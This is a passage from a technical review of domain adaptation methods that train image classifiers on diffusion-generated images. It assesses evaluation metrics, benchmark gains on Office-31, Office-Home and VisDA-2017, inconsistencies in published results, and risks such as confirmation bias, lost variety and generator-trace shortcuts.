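VT-DUDA's choice of classes is also a problem, because its two plots cover only 2 of Office-Home's 780 combinations of task and class (12 tasks with 65 classes each). In the DCDM preprint, Zhang and colleagues plot all six Office-31 tasks, with features from a network trained only on ImageNet. But those plots contain only generated and real target images, so a reader can't see whether the source images were further from the target than the generated ones. For the Target Sampler, they plot features from the final classifier, whose adaptation loss had already pulled the domains together. Plots like these can reveal obvious failures, such as a generated class that splits into two lumps, but they can't measure improvement.

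### Distances within each class

Measuring the distance separately for each class catches some label errors. If a generator swapped the labels "printer" and "projector", the overall distance could still be zero, but the distance between generated "printers" and real printers would be almost 2. Comparing class by class also removes the effect of class proportions.

This test needs more images than Office-31 has. A class with 16 DSLR pictures leaves 8 for testing, and comparing those with 8 generated images gives a standard error of 0.5 for a distance near zero. Averaging over the 31 classes lowers the standard error to about 0.09, which is precise enough to assess the whole set, but the average can't show which classes are bad. The test also misses small amounts of mislabelling. If 12 of 200 "projector" images show printers, as in the earlier example, the distance for that class rises by only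 about 0.12. VisDA-2017 is much better suited to this test because it has thousands of photographs per class.

The comparison has to use the true target labels, which are available on a benchmark. Pseudo-labels would hide the errors that matter most for DCDM. If the classifier has labeled a printer as a projector, that printer counts as a projector both in the generator's training data and in the test, so the comparison does not reveal the error.

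### Label consistency and the oracle's own mistakes

Label consistency directly tests whether generated images match their inherited labels. For VT-DUDA, Qi and colleagues trained an oracle classifier, a ResNet-50, on real target-domain images with their true labels. This classifier assigned the inherited label to 54.12% of the generated images for Art to Clipart and 82.57% for Clipart to Real-World. They used 50 generated images per class, or 3,250 per task, so sampling error is under one percentage point.

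It does not follow that 46% of the labels for Art to Clipart are wrong. Let $c$ be the share of generated images that really show the inherited class, $a$ the oracle's accuracy on those images, and $b$ the chance that it gives the inherited label to an image of something else. Then

$$\text{label consistency} = c\,a + (1-c)\,b .$$

With 65 classes, $b$ is probably small. Setting it to zero gives the share of correct labels for different values of $a$:

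| Oracle's accuracy on correctly labelled images | Correct labels, Art to Clipart | Correct labels, Clipart to Real-World |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54% | 83% |
| 90% | 60% | 92% |
| 80% | 68% | not possible |
| 60% | 90% | not possible |

The last two cells are impossible because an oracle with 80% accuracy could not agree with 82.57% of the labels.

Qi and colleagues report no accuracy for either oracle, so the measurement doesn't show which row applies. Clipart is probably the harder domain for an oracle, because a ResNet-50 with ELS and MUSE's images averages 67% on Clipart and 84% on Real-World. Some of the 28-point difference between the two tasks is therefore likely to be oracle error. Qi and colleagues describe label consistency as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of correct labels.

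Checking the oracle on held-out real images would help, but it would not determine $a$. The oracle may do worse on generated clipart than on real clipart because the style is slightly off, so a low score may reflect wrong style as well as wrong labels. It may also do better, since generators tend to produce typical, uncluttered objects. Having people judge the labels avoids both problems. If they check 200 random images, the standard error is at most 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish 54% correct from 90%.

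A high label consistency score doesn't show that the images are varied. A generator that produced the same perfect image of a mug 50 times would have full label consistency for that class, but a classifier trained on those images would learn very little about mugs.

### Training on generated images and testing on real ones

Label consistency trains a classifier on real images and tests it on generated ones. The functional test does the reverse, so it also detects missing variety, since a classifier trained on images of only one mug would fail on real mugs. The test compares three classifiers, one trained on real source images, one on generated images, and one on real target images with true labels (the oracle). All three are tested on the same real target images.

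A clean functional test would train on the generated images without an adaptation loss, but the four papers report their accuracies with MCC, ELS or SSRT, all of which include one. The closest published result is the DCDM ablation that uses generated images as the only labelled data. Training on them gave higher accuracy than training on the real source images on all four tasks that involve Amazon, by 1.3 to 2.7 points, and made almost no difference on the other two. Since ELS also adapted to the real target images in those runs, this shows that the generated images were a better starting point for adaptation, but not how well they work without it.

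The share of the gap closed puts a result on a common scale:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the method} - \text{source-only accuracy}}{\text{oracle accuracy} - \text{source-only accuracy}} .$$

Earlier work shows that the share of the gap closed also needs careful interpretation. Based on Hoffman and colleagues' figures, CyCADA closed 76% of the gap in pixel accuracy on street scenes but only 41% in mIoU. PixelDA closed 105% of the gap from MNIST to MNIST-M because its classifier beat the oracle. An oracle's accuracy depends on its training set. DSLR has only 16 images per class, so an adapted classifier trained on thousands of source images might well beat an oracle trained on DSLR.

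None of the main result tables for the Target Sampler, DCDM, VT-DUDA or MUSE includes an oracle. An oracle cannot exceed 100%, so assuming an oracle at 100% gives the smallest share of the gap that a method could have closed. The next table makes this assumption for plain ELS and for ELS with the best set of generated images from the two 2026 papers. The last column assumes an oracle at 95% instead, as an illustration.

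| Benchmark | Source only | ELS | ELS with generated images | Share closed, oracle at 100% | Share closed, oracle at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 80.35% | 90.21% | 92.36% (MUSE) | 50% → 61% | 67% → 82% |
| Office-Home | 59.39% | 71.84% | 77.57% (MUSE) | 31% → 45% | 35% → 51% |
| VisDA-2017 | 51.47% | 83.40% | 88.42% (VT-DUDA) | 66% → 76% | 73% → 85% |

At a minimum, ELS with generated images closes between 45% and 76% of the gap, and 10 to 14 points of that come from replacing the real source images with generated ones. The true shares are higher by an unknown amount. For example, if a ResNet-50 oracle reached only 80% on Office-Home, the share there would be 88%. Oracle accuracy is therefore the most useful number missing from this literature, and anyone with the benchmark could measure it by training one ordinary classifier per target domain.

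### A test protocol

The problems above suggest a test that a researcher could run on a benchmark. For Art to Clipart, it would go like this:

1. Set aside half of the roughly 4,400 Clipart images before any training. The generator, the pseudo-labels and the downstream learner use only the other half.
2. Measure the distance between the held-out images and the same number of real Clipart images from the training half. This is the floor, the score that a perfect generator would get. Repeating it with several random samples shows how much the score varies by chance.
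3. Measure the distance from the held-out images to the Art images and to the generated images, with equal numbers and the same class proportions. Improvement is the fall from the first distance to the second, as a share of the fall from the first to the floor. If the generated images are clearly closer to the training half than to the held-out half, the generator has probably copied its training pictures.
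4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several feature extractors, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, CLIP, and a network trained without labels. Leave out the downstream learner's features and, for DCDM, the features of the domain classifier that guided the sampler, because the images or the features have already been optimised to look close there.
5. Measure the distance class by class, using the true labels of the held-out images, and report the worst classes along with the average.
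6. Ask people to name the object in 200 generated images without showing them the inherited labels. Report the oracle's label consistency next to its accuracy on the held-out images.
7. Train three plain classifiers with no adaptation loss, on the Art images, the generated images, and the training half of Clipart with true labels. Give each the same number of images and test all three on the held-out half.

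Someone with a real unlabelled target can't match the class proportions in step 3 or carry out steps 5 and 7. They can still make the other distance measurements. They can also do the human check in step 6, because deciding whether a generated picture shows a stapler requires no target labels.

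## What the benchmark accuracies show

Training on generated images raises average accuracy on every benchmark in the published results for each complete method. The table gives these averages in percent, for ELS on ResNets and SSRT on a transformer. MUSE has no VisDA-2017 results, and VT-DUDA has none with SSRT.

| Training method | VisDA-2017 | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 51.47 | 80.35 | 59.39 |
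| ELS | 83.40 | 90.21 | 71.84 |
| ELS with DCDM | 86.29 | 91.80 | 73.64 |
| ELS with Terra | 86.86 | 91.28 | 76.26 |
| ELS with VT-DUDA | 88.42 | 92.04 | 76.74 |
| ELS with MUSE | | 92.36 | 77.57 |
| SSRT | | 93.50 | 85.43 |
| SSRT with MUSE | | 95.53 | 88.15 |

Two percentage points are harder to gain at 90% accuracy than at 70%, so the share of errors removed is a fairer measure of improvement. On VisDA-2017, ELS misclassifies 16.6% of the photographs (averaged over classes) and ELS with VT-DUDA misclassifies 11.6%, so the generated images remove 30% of the errors.

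| Change | VisDA-2017 | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only → ELS | 66% | 50% | 31% |
| ELS → ELS with DCDM | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| ELS → ELS with Terra | 21% | 11% | 16% |
| ELS → ELS with VT-DUDA | 30% | 19% | 17% |
| ELS → ELS with MUSE | | 22% | 20% |
| SSRT → SSRT with MUSE | | 31% | 19% |

### How much ordinary adaptation contributes

Most of the improvement over a source-only network comes without a generator. On VisDA-2017, the best result in the table is 37 points above the source-only network, and ELS alone accounts for 32 of them. ELS raises accuracy on knives from 11% to 95%. On Office-Home, it accounts for 12 of the 18 points gained.

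MSGD, a 2022 method that adapts through an intermediate domain, is a stronger ordinary baseline than ELS. Zhang and colleagues list its accuracy as 84.60% on VisDA-2017 and 90.80% on Office-31. VT-DUDA makes 25% fewer errors than MSGD on VisDA-2017, compared with 30% fewer than ELS. MUSE makes 17% fewer errors than MSGD on Office-31, compared with 22% fewer than ELS.

Switching from ELS to the transformer method SSRT improves accuracy more than adding generated images to ELS. SSRT without generated images reaches 93.50% on Office-31, while the best ELS result with generated images is 92.36%. SSRT alone also leads ELS with MUSE by almost eight points on Office-Home and nearly 16 points on miniDomainNet, although the ResNet used on miniDomainNet is small (ResNet-18) and its input images are only 96 pixels wide.

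Generated images still help the transformer, even though it is a better network. MUSE's images remove 31% of SSRT's errors on Office-31 and 19% on both Office-Home and miniDomainNet. These reductions are about as large as those for ELS, or larger. The benefit depends a good deal on the generator. Qi and colleagues report that Terra's images add only 0.23 percentage points to SSRT's accuracy on Office-31 and 0.15 on Office-Home.

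### What the Office-31 average hides

Four of the six Office-31 tasks have almost no room left for improvement. SSRT with DCDM's images scores 100% on three of them and 99.90% on the fourth, Amazon to DSLR. The remaining errors are nearly all on Amazon pictures, where SSRT with MUSE scores about 87%.

Two methods with similar averages can also succeed on different tasks. The table shows the change in accuracy from plain ELS, in points.

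| Task | VT-DUDA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon → Webcam | +4.52 | +1.17 |
| DSLR → Webcam | −2.81 | +0.65 |
| Webcam → DSLR | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Amazon → DSLR | +3.68 | +1.08 |
| DSLR → Amazon | +0.39 | +4.09 |
| Webcam → Amazon | +5.21 | +5.93 |
| Average | +1.83 | +2.15 |

Most of VT-DUDA's gain is on the small camera domains, while most of MUSE's is on Amazon. The average gives each task the same weight, although Amazon has 2,817 pictures and DSLR has 498. If every test picture counts equally instead, plain ELS makes about 1,410 mistakes over the six tasks, 94% of them on Amazon pictures. VT-DUDA removes 13% of these mistakes and MUSE removes 21%, a much larger difference than the one between their average accuracies.

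### Tasks and classes that get worse

VT-DUDA's drop on DSLR to Webcam, from 98.78% to 95.97%, is about 22 more mistakes on 795 pictures. Qi and colleagues give standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.12 points for the two figures, so chance in training the classifier does not explain the drop. Leaving out the real DSLR pictures, which show the same physical objects as the webcam pictures, may contribute. Terra and MUSE also leave them out, though, and score 99.21% and 99.43%, so the cause must be at least partly specific to VT-DUDA's images.

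On Office-Home, the complete methods rarely lower accuracy on a task when ELS is the learner. Images generated from noise alone often do, because they replace the real source images without translated images to compensate. With VT-DUDA's noise-only images, accuracy falls on all three tasks that start from Real-World, for both learners, and rises on the other nine. The largest drop is on Real-World to Clipart, from 61.41% to 57.15% with MCC. Real photographs are the most useful source on this benchmark, so replacing them lowers accuracy the most.

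Terra's noise-only images do worse, lowering accuracy on six tasks with each learner and reducing MCC's Office-Home average from 72.24% to 71.84%. However, the gap between Terra's results with the two learners is oddly regular. In the table's order, Terra's accuracy is higher with ELS than with MCC by 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55 points on the first five tasks, and by 0.59, 0.58, 0.57, 0.56 and 0.55 points on the last five. With separate training runs, the gap should vary irregularly from task to task. Qi and colleagues do not comment on the pattern, and without a rerun these rows are weak evidence about Terra.

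On VisDA-2017, vehicles are the difficult classes. Published per-class results cover two ResNet learners, MCC and ELS, each paired with three generators (DCDM, Terra and noise-only VT-DUDA). Truck accuracy is between 57% and 64% in all six combinations, compared with 57.36% for plain ELS. Adding noise-only VT-DUDA images to ELS raises accuracy by 7.9 points on people and 7.8 on buses, but only 0.4 on trucks. Cars, trucks and buses account for half of ELS's average error before these images are added and 58% afterwards. Qi and colleagues give no per-class results for the full VT-DUDA method, so it is unclear which classes its last 0.9 points come from.

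On cars, the most common class in the target, adaptation with generated images is less accurate than no adaptation. The source-only network recognises 76.21% of cars, ELS recognises 66.45%, and none of the six combinations exceeds 74.37%. The source-only network recognises only 6% of trucks, so it probably does well on cars because it labels most large vehicles as cars.

### Whether the figures are comparable

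The source-only, MCC and ELS accuracies in the VT-DUDA and MUSE papers match those in the 2023 DCDM preprint to the second decimal on every task. New training runs would not reproduce them so exactly, so the ordinary baselines in all three papers seem to come from a single set of runs. If the ELS run scored unusually low by chance, the gains of every generator would be inflated.

The MUSE paper gives the wrong image budget for all its DCDM results with MCC and ELS, not only the Office-Home average. The 60 per-task DCDM accuracies it prints for Office-31, Office-Home and miniDomainNet all match the preprint, which used 200 images per class and no translation. In the VT-DUDA paper, Qi and colleagues correctly describe the same numbers as published results from a larger set of images.

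The VT-DUDA paper also mislabels a row in its noise-only comparison. The caption states that Terra used only images generated from noise, but the appendix explains that Terra's Office-31 and VisDA-2017 figures come from its full method. Translated images usually raise accuracy, so the comparison probably understates VT-DUDA's noise-only lead on those two benchmarks. The true gap is unknown.

Independent replication would settle much of this, but the four generators come from only two groups. DCDM and Terra share three authors, and VT-DUDA and MUSE share four. The closest thing to an outside check is the VT-DUDA paper's comparison with Terra, which comes from the other group, but that comparison has another strange pattern. With ELS on Office-Home, the full VT-DUDA method differs from Terra by between 1.34 and 1.48 points on all twelve tasks, scoring higher on eight and lower on four. Differences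 between two methods would normally range from near zero to several points, as they do between MUSE and Terra. The cause could be an error in preparing the table, but VT-DUDA's average lead of 0.48 points over Terra needs a rerun before anyone relies on it.

The DCDM preprint shows neither pattern, and its gains are smaller. With ELS, DCDM removes 17% of the errors on VisDA-2017, 16% on Office-31 and 6% on Office-Home. These are more cautious estimates of what generated images add, although DCDM also uses an older and weaker generator.

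### Gains and run-to-run variation

VT-DUDA's gains over plain ELS are much larger than the variation between runs. In the VT-DUDA paper, both methods have standard deviations below one point over three runs on every Office-Home task. If the tasks vary independently, the twelve-task average varies by only about 0.1 points from run to run, while the gain is 4.90 points. On Office-31, the average varies by about 0.13 points for ELS and 0.06 for VT-DUDA, and the gain is 1.83 points.

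This variation probably covers only the training of the classifier. Both 2026 papers fix the random seed for fine-tuning at 0, and fine-tuning a generator for each run would take many more hours than the papers report. A generator fine-tuned from a different seed could produce better or worse images, and the published spread does not include that difference. Leads of a few tenths of a point between generators, such as VT-DUDA's 0.24 over DCDM and MUSE's 0.32 over VT-DUDA on Office-31, are therefore not established.

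The standard deviations in the MUSE paper are unusable for this purpose. Ten Office-31 entries combine a mean accuracy of 100.00% with a standard deviation between 0.14 and 0.73 points. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so three runs average 100.00% only if all three are perfect, which would make the standard deviation zero. The MUSE paper also gives standard deviations for DCDM, although the VT-DUDA paper, which shares four authors with it, states that only DCDM's published means were available.

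### Has the generator already seen the target?

SDXL may do well on these benchmarks partly because its pretraining included similar pictures, or even the same ones. Amazon product photographs and clipart are common on the web, and the COCO photographs in VisDA-2017 come from Flickr. Stability AI trained SDXL on an internal dataset that it has not published, so outsiders cannot search the dataset for benchmark images.

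If the class knowledge came mainly from pretraining, accuracy on a target should depend little on the choice of source. Office-Home allows a rough test because each target has three possible sources. The table below gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst source, averaged over the four targets. It includes results for two source-free methods, taken from the tables of Huang and colleagues. AaD (2022) uses neither a generator nor a vision-language model, while ProDe (2025) uses guidance from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions.

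| Method | Average gap between best and worst source |
|---|---|
| ELS | 8.4 points |
| ELS with DCDM | 6.7 points |
| ELS with VT-DUDA | 4.4 points |
| AaD | 4.1 points |
| ELS with MUSE | 3.0 points |
| ProDe | 0.9 points |

The gap is smaller for the SDXL-based methods, as expected under the pretraining explanation. But AaD gets nearly as small a gap without a large pretrained model, by using the structure of the target images, so the evidence that SDXL's pretraining is responsible is weak. The evidence for CLIP is strong, since ProDe scores 90.0%, 90.1% and 90.2% on Product from the three sources, which suggests that the source labels hardly affect its accuracy.

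Overlap cannot explain every gain. Saenko and colleagues took the webcam pictures in an office, and such pictures are unlikely to be common on the web. DCDM's generator, pretrained only on ImageNet, raises ELS's accuracy from 93.84% to 96.90% on the Amazon-to-Webcam task. That is more than Terra or MUSE achieves with SDXL on the same task. A cleaner test would use target photographs taken after the generator's release, which its training set could not contain.

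The other concern is that the target images used in training are also the test images. Plain ELS benefits from this too, but generation could increase the advantage, because the generator may produce near-copies of some test images with correct labels, which the classifier then trains on.

The generator is more likely to memorise target images the more often it trains on each one. VT-DUDA fine-tunes for 8,000 steps with eight target images per step, or 64,000 draws in all. With DSLR as the target, that is about 130 draws for each of the 498 images, enough to make memorisation a real possibility. VisDA-2017 has 55,388 target images, so the generator trains on each one about once. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation for the 30% of errors that VT-DUDA removes there, the largest reduction among the ELS results. It remains a possible explanation for part of the Office-31 gains, because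 none of these papers reports accuracy on target images held out from training both the generator and the classifier.

### Methods that use no generated images

Huang and colleagues also report results for recent methods that don't use a generator. These methods do source-free adaptation, a harder setting than UDA. DIFO and ProDe both take guidance from CLIP. The networks are the same as for ELS, with ResNet-50 for the two Office benchmarks and ResNet-101 for VisDA-2017. The ELS row uses images from VT-DUDA for VisDA-2017 and from MUSE for the other two benchmarks.

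| Method | Generated images | VisDA-2017 | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AaD (2022) | No | 88.0 | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| DIFO (2024) | No | 88.6 | 89.3 | 79.4 |
| ProDe (2025) | No | 88.7 | 89.9 | 81.1 |
| ELS with the best generated images (2026) | Yes | 88.42 | 92.36 | 77.57 |
| DPTM (2025) | Yes | 97.6 | 95.8 | 91.2 |

On VisDA-2017, AaD adapts without a generator or source images and comes within half a point of the best ELS result. Generated images cut ELS's errors by 30%, but this only brings ELS to a level that other methods had reached four years earlier. On Office-31, using generated images gives a lead of more than two points over all three methods that don't use them. On Office-Home, ELS with generated images beats AaD by almost five points but trails ProDe by 3.5.

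These comparisons across papers are rough. A source-only ResNet-101 scores between 61% and 64% on VisDA-2017 in Huang and colleagues' tables and 51.47% in the others, so the two sets of experiments differ in more than the adaptation method. The source-only scores agree more closely on Office-31 (80.7% against 80.35%) and Office-Home (62.2% against 59.39%).

Among work from outside the two groups behind the other four generators, DPTM is the strongest evidence that generated images can help. Huang and colleagues' table gives its accuracy on VisDA-2017 as 97.6%, although the gains stated in their text imply 96.9%. Either figure is far above the rest. But DPTM edits target images and trains on a growing set of pseudo-labelled real images, so its success does not confirm the results for generators that create target-like images from noise.

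Among the other generation-based methods in the same tables, only DM-SFDA scores well above the rest, with 93.7% on Office-31 and 79.5% on Office-Home. On Office-Home, four others (CPGA, ASOGE, ISFDA and PS) score between 71.6% and 73.4%, while AaD and TPDS, which generate nothing, reach 72.7% and 73.5%. DATUM, built for segmentation from a single target image, scores 69.2%. Generating images is not enough by itself to beat a good method that works directly on the real target images.

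DIFO and ProDe combine CLIP with a source classifier and unlabelled target images, so their scores do not show how well a vision-language model does alone. Used alone, CLIP turns each class name into a caption such as "a photo of a mug", computes a vector for it, and assigns each image the class whose caption vector is closest to the image's own. It needs no source images, adaptation or generator. Neither the DCDM preprint nor the two 2026 papers include this baseline. It matters for the SDXL-based methods because SDXL encodes its prompts with two text encoders taken from CLIP-type models, so some of what a classifier learns about mugs from SDXL's images may already be available from CLIP directly. If CLIP alone matched ELS with MUSE's images on Office-Home, the generator would be a computationally heavy way to pass on knowledge that a pretrained classifier already has. Testing this would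 take a list of 65 class names and one pass over about 15,500 images.

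## Risks of training on generated images

Most of the harm generated images can do is hard to detect without target labels, because the classifier still scores well on its training images.

### Confirmation bias

In DCDM and the Target Sampler, mistakes in the first classifier's pseudo-labels can enter the final classifier's training data. Researchers call this confirmation bias, which *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) defines as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels.

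Another round of training can lower or raise the error, depending on how the wrong pseudo-labels are distributed. Suppose 1,000 target images form ten groups of 100 lookalikes, 300 images have wrong pseudo-labels, and a new classifier gives every image the most common label in its group. If each group has 30 wrong labels, the new classifier corrects them all. If every image in three groups is mislabeled, it gets the same 300 images wrong. If five groups each have 60 images with the same wrong label, it gets all 500 images in those groups wrong.

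Results with real networks are less clear-cut, but Morerio, Volpi and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern on digits in *Generative Pseudo-label Refinement for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They trained a classifier on one digit dataset, used it to label another, and trained a new classifier on those pseudo-labels. For comparison, they trained one on labels with the same number of errors placed at random. They also trained a class-conditional GAN on the pseudo-labelled images and a classifier on the GAN's output. The last column gives the result of alternating between the GAN and the classifier many times, measured on separate test images. The other results are measured on the target training images.

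| Task | Correct pseudo-labels | New classifier, same labels | New classifier, random mistakes | Classifier trained on GAN images | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 66.9% | 66.0% | 87.9% | 72.5% | 97.3% |
| MNIST to SVHN | 30.0% | 32.1% | 29.3% | 33.7% | 63.4% |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 55.0% | 55.7% | 61.9% | 53.6% | 94.3% |
| USPS to MNIST | 60.8% | 61.9% | 88.1% | 69.2% | 91.8% |
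| MNIST to USPS | 81.9% | 80.7% | 91.9% | 82.4% | 89.3% |

A fresh classifier trained on the pseudo-labels scored within about two points of the old one on every task, so it had learned the errors in the labels too. Deeper networks did no better. On MNIST to SVHN, ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers all reached 30.0% accuracy. Random label errors did much less damage, except on MNIST to SVHN, where 70% of the labels were wrong.

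On USPS to MNIST, the GAN removed some of the label mistakes in its training data. Only 60.8% of its training labels were correct, but an oracle classifier agreed with the requested label on 77.2% of the images it generated. The remaining mistakes were also spread more evenly over the classes, which makes them easier for a classifier to ignore. On MNIST to USPS, the GAN removed none of the mistakes. According to the analysis by Na and colleagues, a diffusion model that fitted its data perfectly would reproduce all the mistakes, so this filtering depends on the generator fitting its data imperfectly.

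In the alternating procedure, the classifier takes a training step on newly generated images, then relabels a batch of real target images, and the GAN takes a step on that batch. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, including MNIST to MNIST-M, where a single pass had not helped. But these tasks use 32-pixel images of digits in ten classes. Morerio and colleagues left Office-31 and VisDA for later because high-resolution GANs take too much compute to train.

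The best evidence for repeated rounds on photographs comes from DPTM. Its accuracy kept rising over ten rounds, but only when its training set included trusted real images. On the four tasks that Huang and colleagues plot, the accuracy of the trusted pseudo-labels was relatively low in the second round and then recovered. A user without target labels could not have known in the second round whether to continue.

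The number of true labels also matters. In *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples*, which tested as few as two labels per class, the accuracy of the final pseudo-labels fell abruptly as labelled images became scarce.

In the table above, agreement between the old and new classifiers was a symptom of the problem, even though it looks reassuring. Training two different UDA methods, such as MCC and ELS, and examining the target images on which they disagree is more informative. A class that loses pseudo-labels round after round is another warning sign.

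Several methods reduce the harm from wrong pseudo-labels. *Domain Adaptation Using Pseudo Labels* (2024) filters the labels in stages, starting with the classifier's confidence. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) uses mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. This makes the network less certain of any single label, including the wrong ones. Labels from clustering can also help early in training, when they may be more accurate than the classifier's predictions. Terra, VT-DUDA and MUSE do not use pseudo-labels in the generator at all, but their downstream learners, such as MCC, can still reinforce confident mistakes.

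### Lost variety

A generator can label every image correctly and still draw too narrow a range of them. Strong guidance makes this worse. Classifier-free guidance with strength $\gamma$ favours images roughly in proportion to

$$p(x\mid c)\left[\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]^{\gamma},$$

and the ratio in brackets is largest for images that could hardly show anything but class $c$. Take two pictures that are equally common among mugs. One is so typical that 95% of pictures like it show mugs, and the other is half hidden behind a monitor, so that only 50% do. With $\gamma=1$ the typical mug comes up 1.9 times as often. With $\gamma=5.5$, the value in DPTM, it comes up about 34 times as often. The half-hidden mug is the one that would teach a classifier more about webcam pictures.

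In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on increasingly large sets of generated and real images, and found the generated images much less effective. They traced most of the shortfall to concepts that the generators could not depict. Generated images did better where real images were scarce or the test images differed a lot from the training images. Unsupervised domain adaptation often meets both conditions.

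*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh et al., 2024) compared Stable Diffusion's output with real images retrieved from the data that Stable Diffusion was trained on. Classifiers trained on the retrieved images performed better. This suggests a baseline for UDA in which one searches a web collection for "clipart mug" images instead of generating them. The VT-DUDA paper's tables do not include this baseline.

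Better-looking generated images are not necessarily better training data. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested thirteen open text-to-image models released from 2022 to 2025. They generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes with each model, trained a ResNet-50 on each set, and tested it on real photographs. With class names as prompts, newer generators produced worse classifiers, although they followed prompts more accurately. In a smaller test on object detection, training on real images gave an average precision of 20.2, compared with 11.9 for images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 3.1 for images from Qwen-Image (2025).

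To find out why, Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured density and coverage in CLIP's feature space. Density counts how many generated images fall inside neighbourhoods drawn around each real image, and coverage is the share of real images whose neighbourhood contains at least one generated image. A generator that produced the same realistic mug 500 times would have high density and very low coverage. Many of the poor generators had high density, so their images were plausible but bunched together. SDXL scored low on both, which suggests that its images had drifted away from the real ones.

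Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the generated images fairly easily, but classifiers trained on generated images did poorly on photographs.

Terra, VT-DUDA and MUSE also use SDXL, but the result does not carry over to them directly. They fine-tune SDXL on the benchmark images, and their classifiers start from ImageNet weights and see real target images. None of this was true here. DPTM gives a closer comparison. With other settings equal, Huang and colleagues got an Office-Home average of 75.6% from both SDXL and the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. SDXL did better on all three tasks with Clipart as the target and worse on all six with Product or Real-World.

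Detailed prompts restore some of the variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training image in two or three sentences and added the description after the class name. This raised both coverage and accuracy, especially for generators that had done badly with class names alone. They call this a best case, because someone generating a dataset from scratch has no real images to describe. In UDA, a captioning model could describe the unlabelled target images. But a caption that names the object is a pseudo-label, and some of these will be wrong. A researcher could remove the object from the caption and keep the setting, as in "on a cluttered desk under fluorescent light".

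Other remedies are weakening the guidance and using translated source images. Measuring coverage against the target images is a useful check because it requires no labels.

### Generator traces as shortcuts

Even generated images that look real carry traces of how they were made. Odunlami and colleagues had a model describe 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then used the descriptions as prompts for four image generators, so the real and generated images had similar content. A network still distinguished real from generated images with near-perfect accuracy for every generator, which Odunlami and colleagues found surprising because many of the generated images are photorealistic.

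Part of the trace in generated images comes from compression. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of three latent diffusion models, with no generation in between, and trained classifiers on the reconstructed images. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| Training images | Full images | Coarse content only | Fine detail only |
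|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 73.0% | 64.5% | 51.6% |
| After Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and decoder | 70.5% | 63.1% | 37.6% |
| After SDXL's | 69.7% | 62.8% | 37.1% |
| After Flux's | 70.6% | 63.4% | 37.7% |

The loss is about three points overall, but about 14 points for a classifier given only fine detail. VT-DUDA and MUSE keep SDXL's encoder and decoder frozen, so fine-tuning does not repair this loss. Better prompts would not repair it either, since detailed captions in the main experiment improved the overall structure of the generated images but hardly improved their texture.

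A trace becomes a shortcut when it helps to predict the label in the training set. If every training image comes from the same generator, the trace appears in all classes and doesn't help to predict the label. Mixing real and generated images is riskier. Suppose the real source has 100 mugs and 10 staplers, and a researcher adds 200 generated images of each. Mugs and staplers are equally common among images with the trace, but mugs outnumber staplers ten to one among images without it. Target photographs have no trace, so a classifier that has learned this pattern will favour "mug" whenever a target picture is unclear. Giving each real stapler ten times the weight of a real mug removes the link between the trace and the label.

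DPTM could run into the same problem. Its trusted real images come mostly from classes that are easy to classify, while its edited images are spread evenly over all classes. In the early rounds, the training images for a difficult class may therefore be almost all edited. This correlation between an image's class and whether it is edited should weaken as the trusted set grows.

Architecture affects the risk. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to four small image datasets. Vision transformers relied on them most and convolutional networks least, and higher learning rates increased the reliance. If this holds for the subtler traces a generator leaves in images, users of SSRT, which is built on a vision transformer, have more reason to check for shortcut learning than users of MCC or ELS on a ResNet.

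Even if a detector can use the trace to spot generated images almost perfectly, the classifier may not use it. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) ran a more direct test on networks trained to recognise which web collection a picture came from. When given 1,000 computer-made textures of 100 by 100 pixels with no recognisable content, the networks assigned most of them to DataComp, where that size is common. They assigned most textures of 640 by 640 pixels to another collection, CC, for the same reason. Image size matters here too, because SDXL's images are 1,024 pixels square and the Office-31 webcam pictures are 640 by 480. Shrinking them to the classifier's input size can leave different marks.

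Two versions of this test would work for UDA, and neither needs target labels:

- Pass textures without content through the generator's encoder and decoder, and compare the classifier's predictions before and after. If the processed textures pile up in particular classes, the trace carries class information.
- Do the same with real target photographs and count how many predictions change. As a yardstick, count how many change after ordinary JPEG compression. If the generator's processing changes far more, the classifier probably depends on its traces.

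The simplest precaution is to resize and compress real and generated images in the same way. A researcher can also pass the real source images through the generator's encoder and decoder, so that the whole labelled set has the trace these leave, though this loses some fine detail. Adversarial methods such as ELS also give partial protection.

Traces can do harm even when no shortcut exists. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) trained several kinds of classifier on mixtures of real and generated brain scans. The risk was clearest in a random forest that used fixed features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The generated scans occupied slightly different regions of the feature space, and adding them blurred the boundaries between tumour types. Keeping only the generated scans with the most typical features did not always produce a better classifier,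 so such a filter needs testing with the classifier that will use the images.

### Wrong class frequencies and unknown classes

The Target Sampler, DCDM and VT-DUDA each generate the same number of images for every class. This is convenient when the target's class proportions are unknown, but it trains the classifier as if rare and common classes were equally likely.

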